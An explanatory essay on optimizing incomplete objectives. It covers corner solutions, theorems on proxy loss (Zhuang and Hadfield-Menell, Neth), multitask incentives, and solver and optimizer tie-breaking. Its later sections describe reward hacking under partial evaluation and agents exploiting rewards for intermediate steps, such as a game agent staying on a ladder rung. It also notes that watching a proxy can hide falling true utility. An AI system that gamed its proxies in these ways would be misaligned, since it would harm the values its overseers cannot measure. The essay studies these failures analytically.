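Optimizing no longer pushes an omitted variable to an extreme once more of the mentioned variables stops raising the score, which economists call satiation. Suppose maths and reading each add one point an hour up to 30 hours and nothing after that. A school with 100 hours needs only 60 to get the top score of 60, so it can give sport anything from 0 to 40 hours without changing the score.

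As with the factory's spare money, nothing reserves these hours for sport. If the total were too small to reach satiation, for example 50 hours, sport would go back to zero.

An exact optimizer can leave sport with no hours even when the subjects' scores are almost at their maximum. Suppose each subject's score is 1 − e^(−*h*/5), where *h* is its hours, so the score climbs quickly and then levels off just below 1. With 50 hours for each of the two subjects, the total is 1.9999 out of a possible 2. Moving 40 hours to sport would leave 30 for each subject and lower the total to 1.9950, a loss of about a quarter of one percent. The optimizer still gives sport nothing, because every extra hour of study raises the total slightly. In a case like this, a small penalty or a minimum number of hours could protect sport while barely lowering the total.

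Otherwise, sport has to help raise the score, as rest did in the factory. Suppose each hour of sport makes every lesson 5 percent more effective than it would be with no sport, so that the score is (2*a* + *b*)(1 + *c*/20). The best plan is then 60 hours of maths and 40 of sport, which scores 360 points, compared with 200 for maths alone. If the benefit were too small, the best plan would again leave the omitted variable at zero.

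| Objective | Maths | Reading | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2*a* + *b* | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| √(2*a* + *b*) | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| *a*² + *b*² | 100 or 0 | 0 or 100 | 0 |
| √*a* + √*b* | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 2√*a* + √*b* | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| one point an hour, up to 30 hours each | 30 or more | 30 or more | 0 to 40 |
| (2*a* + *b*)(1 + *c*/20) | 60 | 0 | 40 |

### What was wrong with Dantzig's menus

One of the two failures in Dantzig's weight-loss diet, the 500 gallons of vinegar, came from a wrong number for a food that was in the objective. Correcting that number would have solved the problem, but Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food.

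The menu included 200 bouillon cubes because the model left out salt. Checking the data would not have revealed the problem, since the menu would have been dangerous even if every figure for bouillon were accurate. Somebody had to know that salt mattered and add it to the model. A limit on salt would have covered every salty food, but Dantzig limited only the bouillon. He remembered the bouillon limit as the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming.

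The linear objective made both failures worse because the two-hundredth cube added as much fullness as the first. Real people get full. If the score had stopped rising at the weight of a good dinner, a menu with 200 cubes could at best have tied with an ordinary one.

A linear objective also explains why molasses replaced bran when Dantzig limited the bran. The new limit cut off one vertex, and the best point moved to another. Loosening a limit can also move the best point. In the NEOS diet, raising the limits on milk and bread from 10 servings to 11 removes corn and lowers the cost from $3.15 to $2.99. Small errors in the data can cause similar jumps.

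Dantzig never found the right set of limits. His wife, Anne, grew tired of the experiment, took some good ideas from the computer's menus, and put him on her own diet, on which he lost 22 pounds.

### Akin's law

A rule of thumb in engineering seems to contradict this. In *Akin's Laws of Spacecraft Design*, Akin wrote that "in nature, the optimum is almost always in the middle somewhere", and advised readers to distrust claims that it lies at an extreme. The laws began as a handout for his spacecraft design class, and he says he learned them mostly by "screwing up". They are an experienced designer's advice and are not based on a count of cases.

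In his blog post *Natural optima occur in the middle*, Cook (2015) pointed out that linear programming instead puts optima at the extremes. He suggested that many things in nature are roughly linear over a useful range but curve near the extremes, which pulls the best point back from the edge. An optimum at an extreme may therefore be a sign that the model is unrealistic.

Some of Cook's readers were less convinced. One suspected selection bias, because problems with an obvious best point at the boundary are too boring for anyone to think of them as optimization problems. The same commenter noticed that Akin's thirteenth law, against making a design any better than its requirements dictate, seems to conflict with his eighth, since a design that only just meets a requirement is at a limit. Another reader mentioned chemical reactions that work best under the most extreme conditions available.

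Biology supplies a more systematic counterexample. In *The number of active metabolic pathways is bounded*, de Groot, van Boxtel and colleagues (2019) proved that, in a mathematical model of a cell growing as fast as possible in an unchanging environment, the number of minimal pathways the cell uses can't exceed the number of constraints on its enzymes. This is much like the limit on the number of foods in Stigler's diet, and it holds even though the chemistry is nonlinear. A later review, *The common message of constraint-based optimization approaches*, applied the same principle to overflow metabolism, in which fast-growing cells excrete substances they could have used for energy. In every model the review covered, the effect results from two constraints on growth. Real cells don't always maximize growth, but where they come close, most of the available pathways should be switched off.

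Akin's law is more convincing as a claim about true utility than about every objective. A spacecraft needs to be light, strong, cheap and reliable, and pushing any one of these to its limit usually ruins another. A model that scores only weight leaves out these tradeoffs. If the real optimum is in the middle and the model's optimum is at an extreme, the model has probably left something out or got something wrong. Read this way, the law supports Russell's concern and would have been a good reason to distrust the solution with 200 bouillon cubes.

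But Akin's test can give false reassurance about omitted variables. The school's plan of 50 hours of maths and 50 of reading looks balanced, and a timetable that lists only those two subjects would pass the test because it leaves out sport, which gets the extreme value of zero hours.

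## Estimating the loss: theorems on incomplete objectives

A school that gives sport no hours may lose very little or a great deal, depending on how much sport matters to it and how bad zero hours would be. Several theorems relate these facts to the size of the loss. The best known are in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the University of California, Berkeley.

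### Why omitted attributes fall to their lower bounds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the state of the world as a list of *attributes*, each of which is something people want more of. Smoke would have to enter the list as clean air. The model has four other parts:

- true utility, which rises whenever one attribute rises and the rest stay the same;
- a cost function, which also rises with every attribute. A state is feasible only if its cost is zero or less, so the function works like total spending minus a budget;
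- a lower bound for each attribute;
- a proxy, which covers only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.

All three functions are continuous. An optimizer starts from the present state of the world and changes it gradually, by any route through feasible states, until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

Theorem 1 states that if this process settles at some point, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. The proof assumes the opposite and finds a contradiction:

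1. Suppose the process settles at a point where an omitted attribute is above its lower bound.
2. Lower that attribute slightly, keeping it above the bound. The proxy stays the same, because it doesn't cover the attribute.
3. The cost falls, because cost rises and falls with every attribute. This leaves some room under the constraint.
4. Since the cost function never jumps, a small enough increase in one of the covered attributes fits into that room.
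5. The increase raises the proxy. The new point is therefore feasible and scores higher than the old one, so the process can't have settled at the old one.

In the factory, this is the exchange of safety spending for widgets, which continues until no safety spending is left.

The proof holds whether returns diminish or increase, but its assumptions exclude most of the exceptions in earlier sections. If orders stop at 30 widgets, making more no longer raises the proxy, and step 5 fails. If tired workers produce less, cutting their rest may not make room for more output, and step 3 fails. The theorem's conclusion, that omitted variables go to a limit, therefore applies only where every variable trades off against every other.

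The proof doesn't use true utility, as Neth points out, so the theorem can't show that the result is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the result "may not even be suboptimal".

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 requires that, for every level of true utility *u*, the states that the cost function allows and that score at least *u* form a compact set (one that is bounded and includes its boundary). This set ignores the lower bounds for now. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually either exceed the budget or push true utility below *u*.

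According to the theorem, this condition holds if and only if the following is true:

For any level *u* and any attribute that a proxy omits, optimizing the proxy eventually brings true utility to *u* or lower if the attribute's lower bound is low enough.

For a loss of any size, the theorem shows that there is a lower bound low enough to allow it. If the lower bound is already fixed, like zero for a safety budget, the theorem doesn't guarantee a loss of any particular size. People who cite the result for the claim that an incomplete objective leads to unlimited harm leave out the condition that the lower bound is chosen to fit the loss.

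An example from Neth shows how this works. The attributes are happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, and the constraint is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

True utility is *x* + *y*, and the proxy is *x* alone. Neth sets both lower bounds at 0. The table also shows what happens if beauty can fall below 0.

| Lower bound for beauty | Happiness at the proxy's best point | True utility there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
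| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Lowering beauty below zero, however far, raises happiness by less than 0.08. The optimizer lowers it anyway, because beauty has no weight in the proxy.

An attribute's *sensitivity* is the true utility gained per extra unit of cost spent on it. By Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 1, a problem meets the compactness condition if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and shrinks towards zero, if utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if an extra unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed positive amount. Returns then diminish so strongly that giving up one attribute for more of another must eventually reduce true utility.

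These requirements are sufficient but not necessary. Neth's example violates the third requirement, because 2ʸ flattens out as *y* falls, but still meets the compactness condition. A problem that fails the compactness condition isn't necessarily safe. With a budget of *m* + 10*s* ≤ 150 and a true utility of *m* + 12*s*, the restaurant fails it because the exchange rates never change. Yet if satisfaction could fall forever, each point lost would add 10 to true utility through extra meals and subtract 12 through lower satisfaction, for a net loss of 2. The theorem covers all possible proxies, so failing the condition means only that at least one of them doesn't lead to unlimited losses.

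### A recommender system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the sum of the squares of the attributes cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers use revenue plus engagement as the proxy.

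The highest feasible true utility is 20, with each attribute at 5. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are each √50, or about 7.07, and the other two attributes are at 0. True utility is then about 14.1, which is 5.9 below its maximum.

Whether the designers end up worse off depends on where they started. True utility falls from 16 to 14.1 if they start with 4 of each attribute, but rises from 12 to 14.1 if they start with 3 of each. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plots show a loss for every pair of attributes the proxy might cover, but when the proxy adds the two together, a loss occurs only if the starting total is above 14.1.

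The paper explains the loss by saying that its example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but this is true only while the attributes are positive. Because the attributes are squared, a diversity of −3 uses as much capacity as a diversity of 3. The system would therefore gain nothing by pushing diversity and well-being below zero, even if it could, and both would settle at 0. With this proxy, true utility ends at 14.1 however low the bounds are.

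A practical test for unlimited losses is therefore whether making the omitted variable worse keeps freeing resources after it is already bad. A company can save money by cutting its training budget to zero, but letting its staff become even less skilled after that saves nothing more.

### Comparing the result with today

Neth has two objections to the compactness condition. The first is that it is too weak to show that optimizing a proxy does any harm. His example meets the condition, but if happiness and beauty both start at 2, optimizing happiness raises true utility from 4 to 4.25. Beauty can't fall below 0, which Neth says limits the damage.

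Neth's second objection is that the compactness condition is too strong, because it excludes any true utility with a worst possible value. If no state can score below 0, the set in the theorem contains every state the cost function allows, so it extends downwards forever and isn't compact. To show that this has little to do with harm, Neth passes *x* + *y* through an S-shaped function that squeezes every score into the range between 0 and 1. The ranking of states, the best state and the corner that the proxy chooses all stay the same, but the compactness condition now fails. Many people believe there is a limit to how bad things can get, and they couldn't use Theorem 2.

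Neth proposes two conditions that use the real lower bounds instead:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted attribute is above its lower bound today, and every feasible state in which it is at that bound is worse than today.

Together with Theorem 1, Minimal Balance implies that the proxy's best point is worse than the best possible state. Actual Balance implies that this point is worse than doing nothing.

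In Neth's example, the best state has happiness and beauty at about 3.32 each, so Minimal Balance holds wherever the world starts. If both start at 3, true utility is 6, but it can be at most 4.25 with beauty at 0, so Actual Balance holds and the proxy does harm. If both start at 2, Actual Balance fails and the proxy helps.

He also defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best possible true utility minus the true utility at the proxy's best point. *Actual proxy loss* replaces the best possible true utility with today's, so a negative value is a gain.

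| Starting point | True utility at the start | After optimizing the proxy | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness and beauty at 2 | 4 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −0.25 |
| Happiness and beauty at 3 | 6 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| Recommender, all four at 3 | 12 | 14.14 | 5.86 | −2.14 |
| Recommender, all four at 4 | 16 | 14.14 | 5.86 | 1.86 |

Ideal proxy loss is also the most utility worth giving up to replace the proxy with true utility. If the recommender's designers could measure and optimize all four attributes by giving up the equivalent of 3 points of utility, they would come out 2.86 points ahead.

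The last row of the table shows that a proxy can do harm even when Actual Balance fails. Starting from 4 of each attribute, a total of 16, the designers could let diversity fall to 0, raise the other three to 5.77 and reach a total of 17.3. The same is true of well-being, so neither attribute satisfies the condition alone. But the proxy sends both to 0, which lowers the total to 14.1.

A more direct test is to set all the omitted attributes to their lower bounds at once, find the highest feasible true utility, and compare it with today's. If this maximum is lower than today's utility, optimizing the proxy must eventually do harm, provided the assumptions of Theorem 1 hold. If it is higher, the result depends on how the proxy balances the attributes it covers.

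None of these tests requires a precise formula for everything people value. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance requires only knowing which states are best. But somebody still has to judge that the omitted attributes matter. Neth supports this judgement by comparing attributes to people bargaining over a fixed budget, where a fair settlement would be unlikely to leave nothing for everyone excluded from the bargaining. The comparison is persuasive for diversity and well-being, which designers leave out because they are hard to measure, but less so for attributes they leave out because they don't matter.

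### Paying people for part of a job

Economists studied a similar problem long before AI researchers did. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone who does several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a teacher who divides effort between basic skills, which standardized tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which they don't.

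The best bonus for test results depends on how the two kinds of teaching interact. Leaving out a term for the teacher's dislike of risk, their formula is:

bonus = value of basic skills − (value of higher-order thinking × amount displaced).

The amount displaced is how much effort on higher-order thinking the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. If a unit of each is worth 1, the best bonus is 0.5 when each extra unit displaces half a unit, and zero when it displaces a whole unit. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, so that each extra unit adds half a unit, the best bonus rises to 1.5. The factory test measured the sign of this interaction by solving the problem repeatedly.

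Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme case is a contractor remodelling a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and without those the job is worthless. The contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how they are divided. On a fixed wage, the contractor can therefore follow the owner's instructions and give some time to both. With any bonus for finishing on time, however small, time spent on details reduces the contractor's pay, so attention to detail drops to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the owner does best by offering no bonus.

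Even a tiny bonus produces a corner solution here because the contractor finds an hour equally tiring on any task. Reducing the bonus doesn't prevent this unless it reaches zero. Similarly, multiplying an optimizer's whole objective by 0.01 doesn't change its best plan.

Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that home remodelling contracts rarely include incentives for finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often do. They say this is because commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality. The pattern fits the theory but isn't a strict test of it because, as they note, homeowners often change the design midway, which would cancel any incentive tied to a deadline.

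In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the same model to AI systems whose evaluations cover only some aspects of quality. They assume that training gives the system some of its developers' real aims, so the unmeasured qualities keep a reduced weight. The system puts less effort into them than the developers would want, but effort drops to zero only if the first bit of effort has a limited payoff.

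In the school example with square-root scores, omitting reading loses more than underweighting it. If maths and reading matter equally but reading has half the weight of maths in the objective, the best plan under that objective is 80 hours of maths and 20 of reading. True utility is then 13.4 instead of 14.1, a loss of 5 percent. If reading has no weight, it gets no hours, and the loss is 29 percent.

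Wang and Huang also argue that the distortion grows without bound as AI agents gain more tools. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking, and ten tools make 45 pairs while 100 make 4,950, so evaluations are unlikely to keep up. But even in their own model, measuring a smaller share of the qualities doesn't necessarily increase the loss. Suppose there are 100 equally important qualities with square-root returns, and only one is measured. If each of the others has half the weight of the measured one, together they still get about 96 percent of the effort, and the loss is 0.5 percent. If the others have no weight, the loss is 90 percent. The loss can therefore depend far more on how much weight the unmeasured qualities keep than on how many there are.

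### Objectives that leave nothing out

Adding the missing attributes to the objective doesn't guarantee a good result. Cross and colleagues study proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. They prove that if true utility is low at any state where no attribute can increase without another decreasing, some proxy of this kind will lead an optimizer there.

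The recommender has such a state, with revenue at 10 and everything else at 0. Optimizing a proxy equal to the square of revenue plus half the sum of the squares of the other three attributes leads to this state, because squaring gives increasing returns. The proxy scores 100 there, compared with 62.5 when all four attributes are at 5. True utility ends at 10, lower than the 14.1 that resulted from leaving two attributes out.

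Cross and colleagues prove only that a bad proxy exists, not that anyone is likely to choose it. Another of their theorems, which has the same limitation, shows that a proxy can be nearly right almost everywhere and still be highest at the worst possible state. They build such a proxy by adding a very thin spike to true utility at that state. They describe the result as not particularly natural and give no probability that training would produce it. Someone with a particular proxy will learn more by finding its highest point than by knowing that a worse proxy exists.

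Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a more natural mistake, rewarding a step towards a goal as if it were valuable in itself. Their example has three states, which can be thought of as waiting, a chore and a goal. With the numbers chosen here, the true rewards per step are 0 for waiting, −1 for the chore and 100 for the goal. An attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds only 1 percent of the time. From the chore, the system can stay or move on to the goal, after which it returns to waiting. The best policy is to keep moving, which earns an average of 0.97 per step.

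Now suppose the designer gives the chore a reward of 1 instead of −1 because it leads to the goal. This error is small on a scale that goes up to 100. But a system that stays at the chore forever now earns 1 per step, while one that keeps moving earns 0.99. The optimizer therefore stays, and the true average reward falls to −1, the lowest possible. It would have kept moving if the chore's reward had been 0.98.

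This is also a corner solution. The possible shares of time spent in the three states form a flat-sided region, and the average reward is linear in those shares. A slight change in the rewards moves the best point from one corner to another, so the system spends all its time on the chore.

Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little of a state's usefulness into its reward can cause this outcome in their example, if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach. For a mixture of 10 percent, their proof requires a goal reward above 900 and a success rate below one in 30. As in Theorem 2, they fix the size of the error first and then choose an environment where it is disastrous. The order matters because in any one version of the example, a small enough error does no harm. They don't extend the theorem to other environments, but they describe similar behaviour in the video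 game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent had to use a ladder to get a key and its learned reward made it stay on the top rung.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower limit on how much information a designer must put into a proxy for a highly capable agent to optimize it safely. The limit is the rarity of safe outcomes, measured in bits, divided by the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome.

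For example, suppose that true utility runs from −1 to 1, that anything below 0.5 counts as a catastrophe, and that optimizing an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01. The first number is then about 2.3 bits. If the agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being able to bring about a given outcome, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the requirement could be much larger, since describing one outcome might take terabytes and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

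The theorem doesn't establish which figure is realistic. It also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one blackout is bad doesn't help predict whether the next one is. A second version assigns one value to each group of similar outcomes, but the values of different groups are still independent. People's values have far more structure than that, which should make them easier to specify.

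### When the harm arrives

The theorems about omitted attributes describe where optimization ends, but in the recommender example much can change before then. If all four attributes start at 4, they use only 64 of the available capacity of 100. The optimizer could first raise revenue and engagement until the capacity runs out, then cut diversity and well-being to raise them further.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
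|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Capacity runs out | 5.83 | 4 | 11.66 | 19.66 |
| Back to the starting total | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

On this route, the designers are better off than at the start until the proxy reaches 99 percent of its maximum. Over the last 1 percent, their true utility falls by almost 2 points.

The model also allows a much worse route. The system could cut diversity and well-being to 0 almost at once, while revenue and engagement rose slowly. True utility would drop from 16 to about 8 before recovering to 14.14. The proxy would rise throughout, so monitoring it would not reveal the drop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without further assumptions about the route, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch the system off immediately.

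A more encouraging result holds for a system that never wastes resources, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to increase a covered one. If the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities at the starting point, and assigns them the same value as true utility does, small improvements in the proxy also improve true utility. The guarantee applies only near that point, and the theorem doesn't give the size of the region where it holds.

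The model also doesn't specify how long optimization takes. The four stages in the table could take an afternoon or 50 years, and an optimizer with limited time or ability might never reach the last one. Neth accepts that his conclusions apply only in the long run, and that conclusions about the short run would require stronger assumptions about how the optimizer moves.

For someone with a real system, the most important assumption is that the attributes compete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell build this into the cost function, and Holmstrom and Milgrom build it into the contractor's limited hours. Neither result is evidence that revenue and diversity compete on a real website. If varied content keeps people from leaving, they may not. The test of fixing the omitted variable at several values would show whether they do, but only if the site ran it on real users instead of a model.

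## Finding which of several equally good solutions is chosen

When the factory's customers order only 30 widgets, any safety spending from 0 to 40 allows the best score. An optimizer still has to return a single amount, which depends on how its algorithm searches. Two programs can therefore solve the same model correctly and return very different amounts for safety.

### Solvers for linear problems

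The factory's feasible set has four vertices: nothing spent, 30 widgets with no safety spending, 30 widgets with 40 spent on safety, and no widgets with 100 spent on safety. The simplex method stops at the first vertex it reaches that has no better neighbour. If it starts from nothing spent, it raises production to 30 widgets and stops with safety at 0. If it starts from 100 spent on safety, it shifts spending from safety to widgets until production reaches 30, and stops with safety at 40.

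Either way, the safety budget ends up at the top or bottom of the range in which it doesn't affect the objective value. According to Gurobi, the simplex algorithm may switch from one end to the other if the user changes its parameters. Changing a software setting could therefore cut the factory's safety budget from 40 to 0 even if the orders, prices and objective stayed the same.

*Interior-point* methods, also known as barrier methods, move through the inside of the feasible set. They add a penalty that becomes infinite at every limit, then weaken it in stages. The score approaches the best possible, but even a very weak penalty separates plans that would otherwise tie. The method ends near the *analytic centre* of the set of best plans. This is the point where the product of the distances to the limits is largest, leaving out any limit that binds at every best plan. In the factory, safety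 is *s* above its lower limit and 40 − *s* below the point where the money runs out. The product *s*(40 − *s*) is largest at *s* = 20.

In *Determine the solution from the optimal facet in LP*, Taejoon asked on Gurobi's support forum how the solver picks one of many optimal solutions. Gurobi's reply gave the example of minimizing *y* when *x* and *y* both lie between 0 and 1. Every point with *y* = 0 is optimal, and the barrier method converges to the analytic centre of these points, *x* = ½. The reply added that no optimal solution has more non-zero variables than the analytic centre.

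The centre also depends on how the modeller writes the limits. Adding a rule that safety spending can't exceed 60 excludes none of the best plans, but it changes the product to *s*(40 − *s*)(60 − *s*), which is largest at about 15.7. Solvers also often simplify a model before solving it. Because safety spending only uses up money, the simplification may fix it at 0 before the barrier method starts.

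Even a central solution can leave every omitted variable near the bottom of its range. If 100 omitted items share the factory's spare 40, then at a vertex either one item gets all 40 or every item gets nothing. At the analytic centre, each item gets 40/101, or about 0.396, and the same amount is left unused, so all 100 items are in the lowest 1% of the range from 0 to 40.

### The clean-up step

Most users of a barrier method never see the central solution, because the solver normally then runs a step called *crossover*, which converts that solution to a vertex. Gurobi's manual page *Crossover* describes three phases. The solver pushes the variables to their bounds, does the same with the shadow prices and related quantities, and then uses the simplex method to correct any violations the pushes caused. The order of the two pushes depends on the settings. In the factory, crossover would move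 safety from 20 to either 0 or 40.

Crossover does push an omitted variable to the end of its range without improving the objective. It does this to reach a vertex, where few variables are non-zero, which can be convenient. According to LINDO's *Barrier Crossover*, users who don't need this can save time by switching crossover off. LINDO's *BCROSS* describes the solution they then get as, loosely, the "average" of all the tied solutions. Crossover is on by default in both LINDO's and Gurobi's solvers, although Gurobi doesn't offer it for quadratic problems.

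Gurobi's manual treats the vertices and the middle point as equally correct, and advises users who prefer one to state the preference in the objective. For the factory, changing the objective from *w* to *w* + 0.001*s* is enough. Safety spending then adds a little to the score and doesn't reduce widget output until it reaches 40, so the best plan is 30 widgets and 40 on safety. The added weight can't be too small, because by default the simplex method can treat two solutions as tied if the weight that separates them is below one millionth.

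### Gradient descent

Neural networks learn by a different method, *gradient descent*. The objective is to minimize the *loss*, a measure of error. At each step, the algorithm calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each variable and moves the variable downhill by that slope times a small number, the *learning rate*. A variable that doesn't affect the loss has a slope of zero, so it stays where it started.

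Suppose the factory uses gradient descent to minimize (*w* − 30)², starting with no widgets and 10 spent on safety. Production rises to 30, and safety spending stays at 10. This is reassuring if somebody chose the 10 carefully, but gradient descent would also preserve a careless choice.

Training often includes *weight decay*, which shrinks every variable by a small fraction at each step. At 1% a step, safety spending would fall from 10 to 3.7 after 100 steps and to less than 0.07 after 500. A neural network weight can be positive or negative, so zero is usually in the middle of its range. But safety spending can't go below zero, so weight decay produces a corner solution without any contribution from the loss.

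Noise can move safety away from its starting value, but only if it acts on safety directly. If each step also moves safety up or down by 0.01 at random, its typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. That distance would be about 1 after 10,000 steps, and after millions of steps safety could be anywhere from 0 to 40. Training algorithms usually estimate the slope from a random sample of the data, which makes it noisy, but this noise doesn't move a variable that is irrelevant to every example, because its slope is zero in every sample.

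| Method | Safety spending with orders for 30 widgets |
|---|---|
| Simplex, starting from nothing spent | 0 |
| Simplex, starting from 100 on safety | 40 |
| Interior-point, without crossover | about 20 |
| Interior-point, with crossover | 0 or 40 |
| Gradient descent, starting from 10 | 10 |
| The same with weight decay | close to 0 |
| The same with direct noise and no decay | anywhere from 0 to 40 |

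Large language models contain variables of this kind. A model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and stores a list of numbers for each one. Developers often choose the tokens using different text from the training data, so some tokens rarely or never occur in training. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* that the numbers a model uses to read such a token stay at their starting values, which are typically small, or tend to zero if weight decay applies to them.

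Land and Bartolo used this to find neglected tokens, and confirmed that 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary was badly under-trained in most of the models they tested. One such token, "SolidGoldMagikarp", is notorious for causing strange behaviour, and others can produce garbled text. The numbers that represent these tokens are far from extreme, but they are harmful because nobody trained them.

Training changes the numbers a model uses to write a token even if the token never occurs in the text, because every step lowers the probability of all tokens other than the correct next one. If the model uses the same numbers for reading and writing, training therefore constrains the numbers for absent tokens too.

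### A tie between two variables

Variables can also tie when the objective includes all of them. The loss (*x* + *y* − 2)² is zero wherever *x* and *y* add up to 2. Its slope is 2(*x* + *y* − 2) for both variables, so gradient descent always changes them by equal amounts, and the difference between them never changes:

- from (0, 0), where the difference is 0, it reaches (1, 1);
- from (3, 0), where the difference is 3, it reaches (2.5, −0.5).

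The loss depends only on the sum, so the difference stays at its starting value, just as safety did. In both cases, the run ends at the point on the line *x* + *y* = 2 nearest to its start. If neither variable can be negative, the run from (3, 0) ends at (2, 0) instead, with *y* at its lower limit. A different starting point would have avoided that corner. Weight decay of 1% a step would shrink a difference of 3 to about 1.1 after 100 steps, so in the long run both starting points lead to nearly the same answer, with a sum slightly below 2.

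This example is a small case of *least squares*, which fits a model to data by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. When a linear model has more weights than data points, many choices of weights usually fit perfectly. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) states the standard result that if gradient descent starts with all weights at zero, it converges to the *minimum norm* solution, the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum.

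Each step adds multiples of the data points to the weights, so the weights never move in a direction that leaves all the predictions unchanged. Any other perfect fit differs from the result by a movement in such a direction, at right angles to the result. By Pythagoras's theorem, that movement increases the sum of squares, so the result has the smallest sum of any perfect fit. The sum is 2 at (1, 1), compared with 4 at (2, 0) and 6.5 at (2.5, −0.5). Rescaling the variables can change which solution has the smallest sum.

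A minimum-norm solution spreads the required total across many variables. Suppose the loss is (S − 2)², where S is the sum of 1,000 variables. Gradient descent from zero sets each variable to 0.002. At a vertex of the set of non-negative solutions, one variable would be 2 and the other 999 would be zero.

### Weights that grow forever

Some problems have no best point, and on these gradient descent can increase weights without limit. Soudry and colleagues studied *logistic regression*, which sorts examples into two groups by giving each a score, a weighted sum of its features. The loss for each example is log(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* is the score, with its sign reversed for one group so that a positive *z* is always correct.

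If some choice of weights classifies every example correctly, doubling all the weights lowers the loss further. With a single example and a single weight *w*, the loss might be log(1 + e^(−*w*)), which approaches zero as *w* grows but never reaches it. Starting from zero with a learning rate of 1, gradient descent brings *w* to about 6.9 after 1,000 steps and 13.8 after a million.

Soudry and colleagues proved that whenever a flat boundary can separate the two groups, the size of the weights grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, while gradient descent approaches the boundary with the largest *margin*, meaning the greatest distance from the nearest example. Many other boundaries also allow the loss to approach zero, and the margin doesn't appear in the loss, so here too the algorithm determines which solution is chosen. The boundary converges very slowly, because the error in its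 direction usually shrinks only in proportion to one over the logarithm of the number of steps, while the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps.

These weights grow because increasing them always improves the loss a little, much as both quantities grew in GAMS's example of an unbounded model, so they are not omitted variables. A weight on a feature that is zero in every example would stay at its initial value.

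### The optimizers that train large networks

Developers rarely train large networks with plain gradient descent. *Adam*, a widely used alternative, divides the recent average of each weight's slope by the slope's recent typical size. A weight whose slope keeps the same sign therefore moves by about one learning rate per step, even if the slope is tiny. *AdamW*, a version of Adam, also shrinks each weight directly at each step, by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a decay setting.

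Together, these rules limit the size of a weight. At each step, a steady slope pushes the weight outwards by about the learning rate, and decay pulls it back by the learning rate times the decay setting times the weight. The two balance when the weight equals 1 divided by the decay setting, which is 10 for a setting of 0.1. Xie and Li (2024) proved a general version in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* for training that uses all the data at every step. Under mild conditions on AdamW's settings, if it converges, the result satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for minimizing the loss under the constraint that no weight exceeds that limit in size.

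In the single-weight example, AdamW with weight decay set to 0.1 ends at a weight of 10. The decay keeps the weight from growing indefinitely by limiting its size, and the best point within that limit is a corner.

Muon, a newer optimizer used for large language models, updates a whole matrix of weights at a time and gives all directions in each update equal strength. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) showed that with weight decay, Muon also limits the most that a matrix can stretch any input to 1 divided by the decay setting. This bounds combinations of weights as well as single ones.

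Without decay, Muon can increase weights much faster than gradient descent, because its steps don't get smaller as the slope flattens. In *MuonGS*, Glentis, Li and Hong (2026) constructed a worst case in which two weights start at −4. With a learning rate of 0.04, Muon takes them to −4,004 in 100,000 steps. With a decay setting of 0.2, they would settle at −5. Glentis and colleagues found smaller differences between controlled and uncontrolled weights in real language-model training. They propose removing the part of each update that points directly towards or away from zero, which limits growth to the square root of the number of steps.

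The size of a network's weights depends partly on the training recipe. *AdaMuon* (2025) reports that in large-scale training with Muon, weights can become too large for a common 16-bit number format to store precisely, and describes weight decay as part of the remedy. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the usual form of weight decay makes weights shrink steadily after the opening phase of training, while a form that changes with the learning rate keeps their overall size roughly constant.

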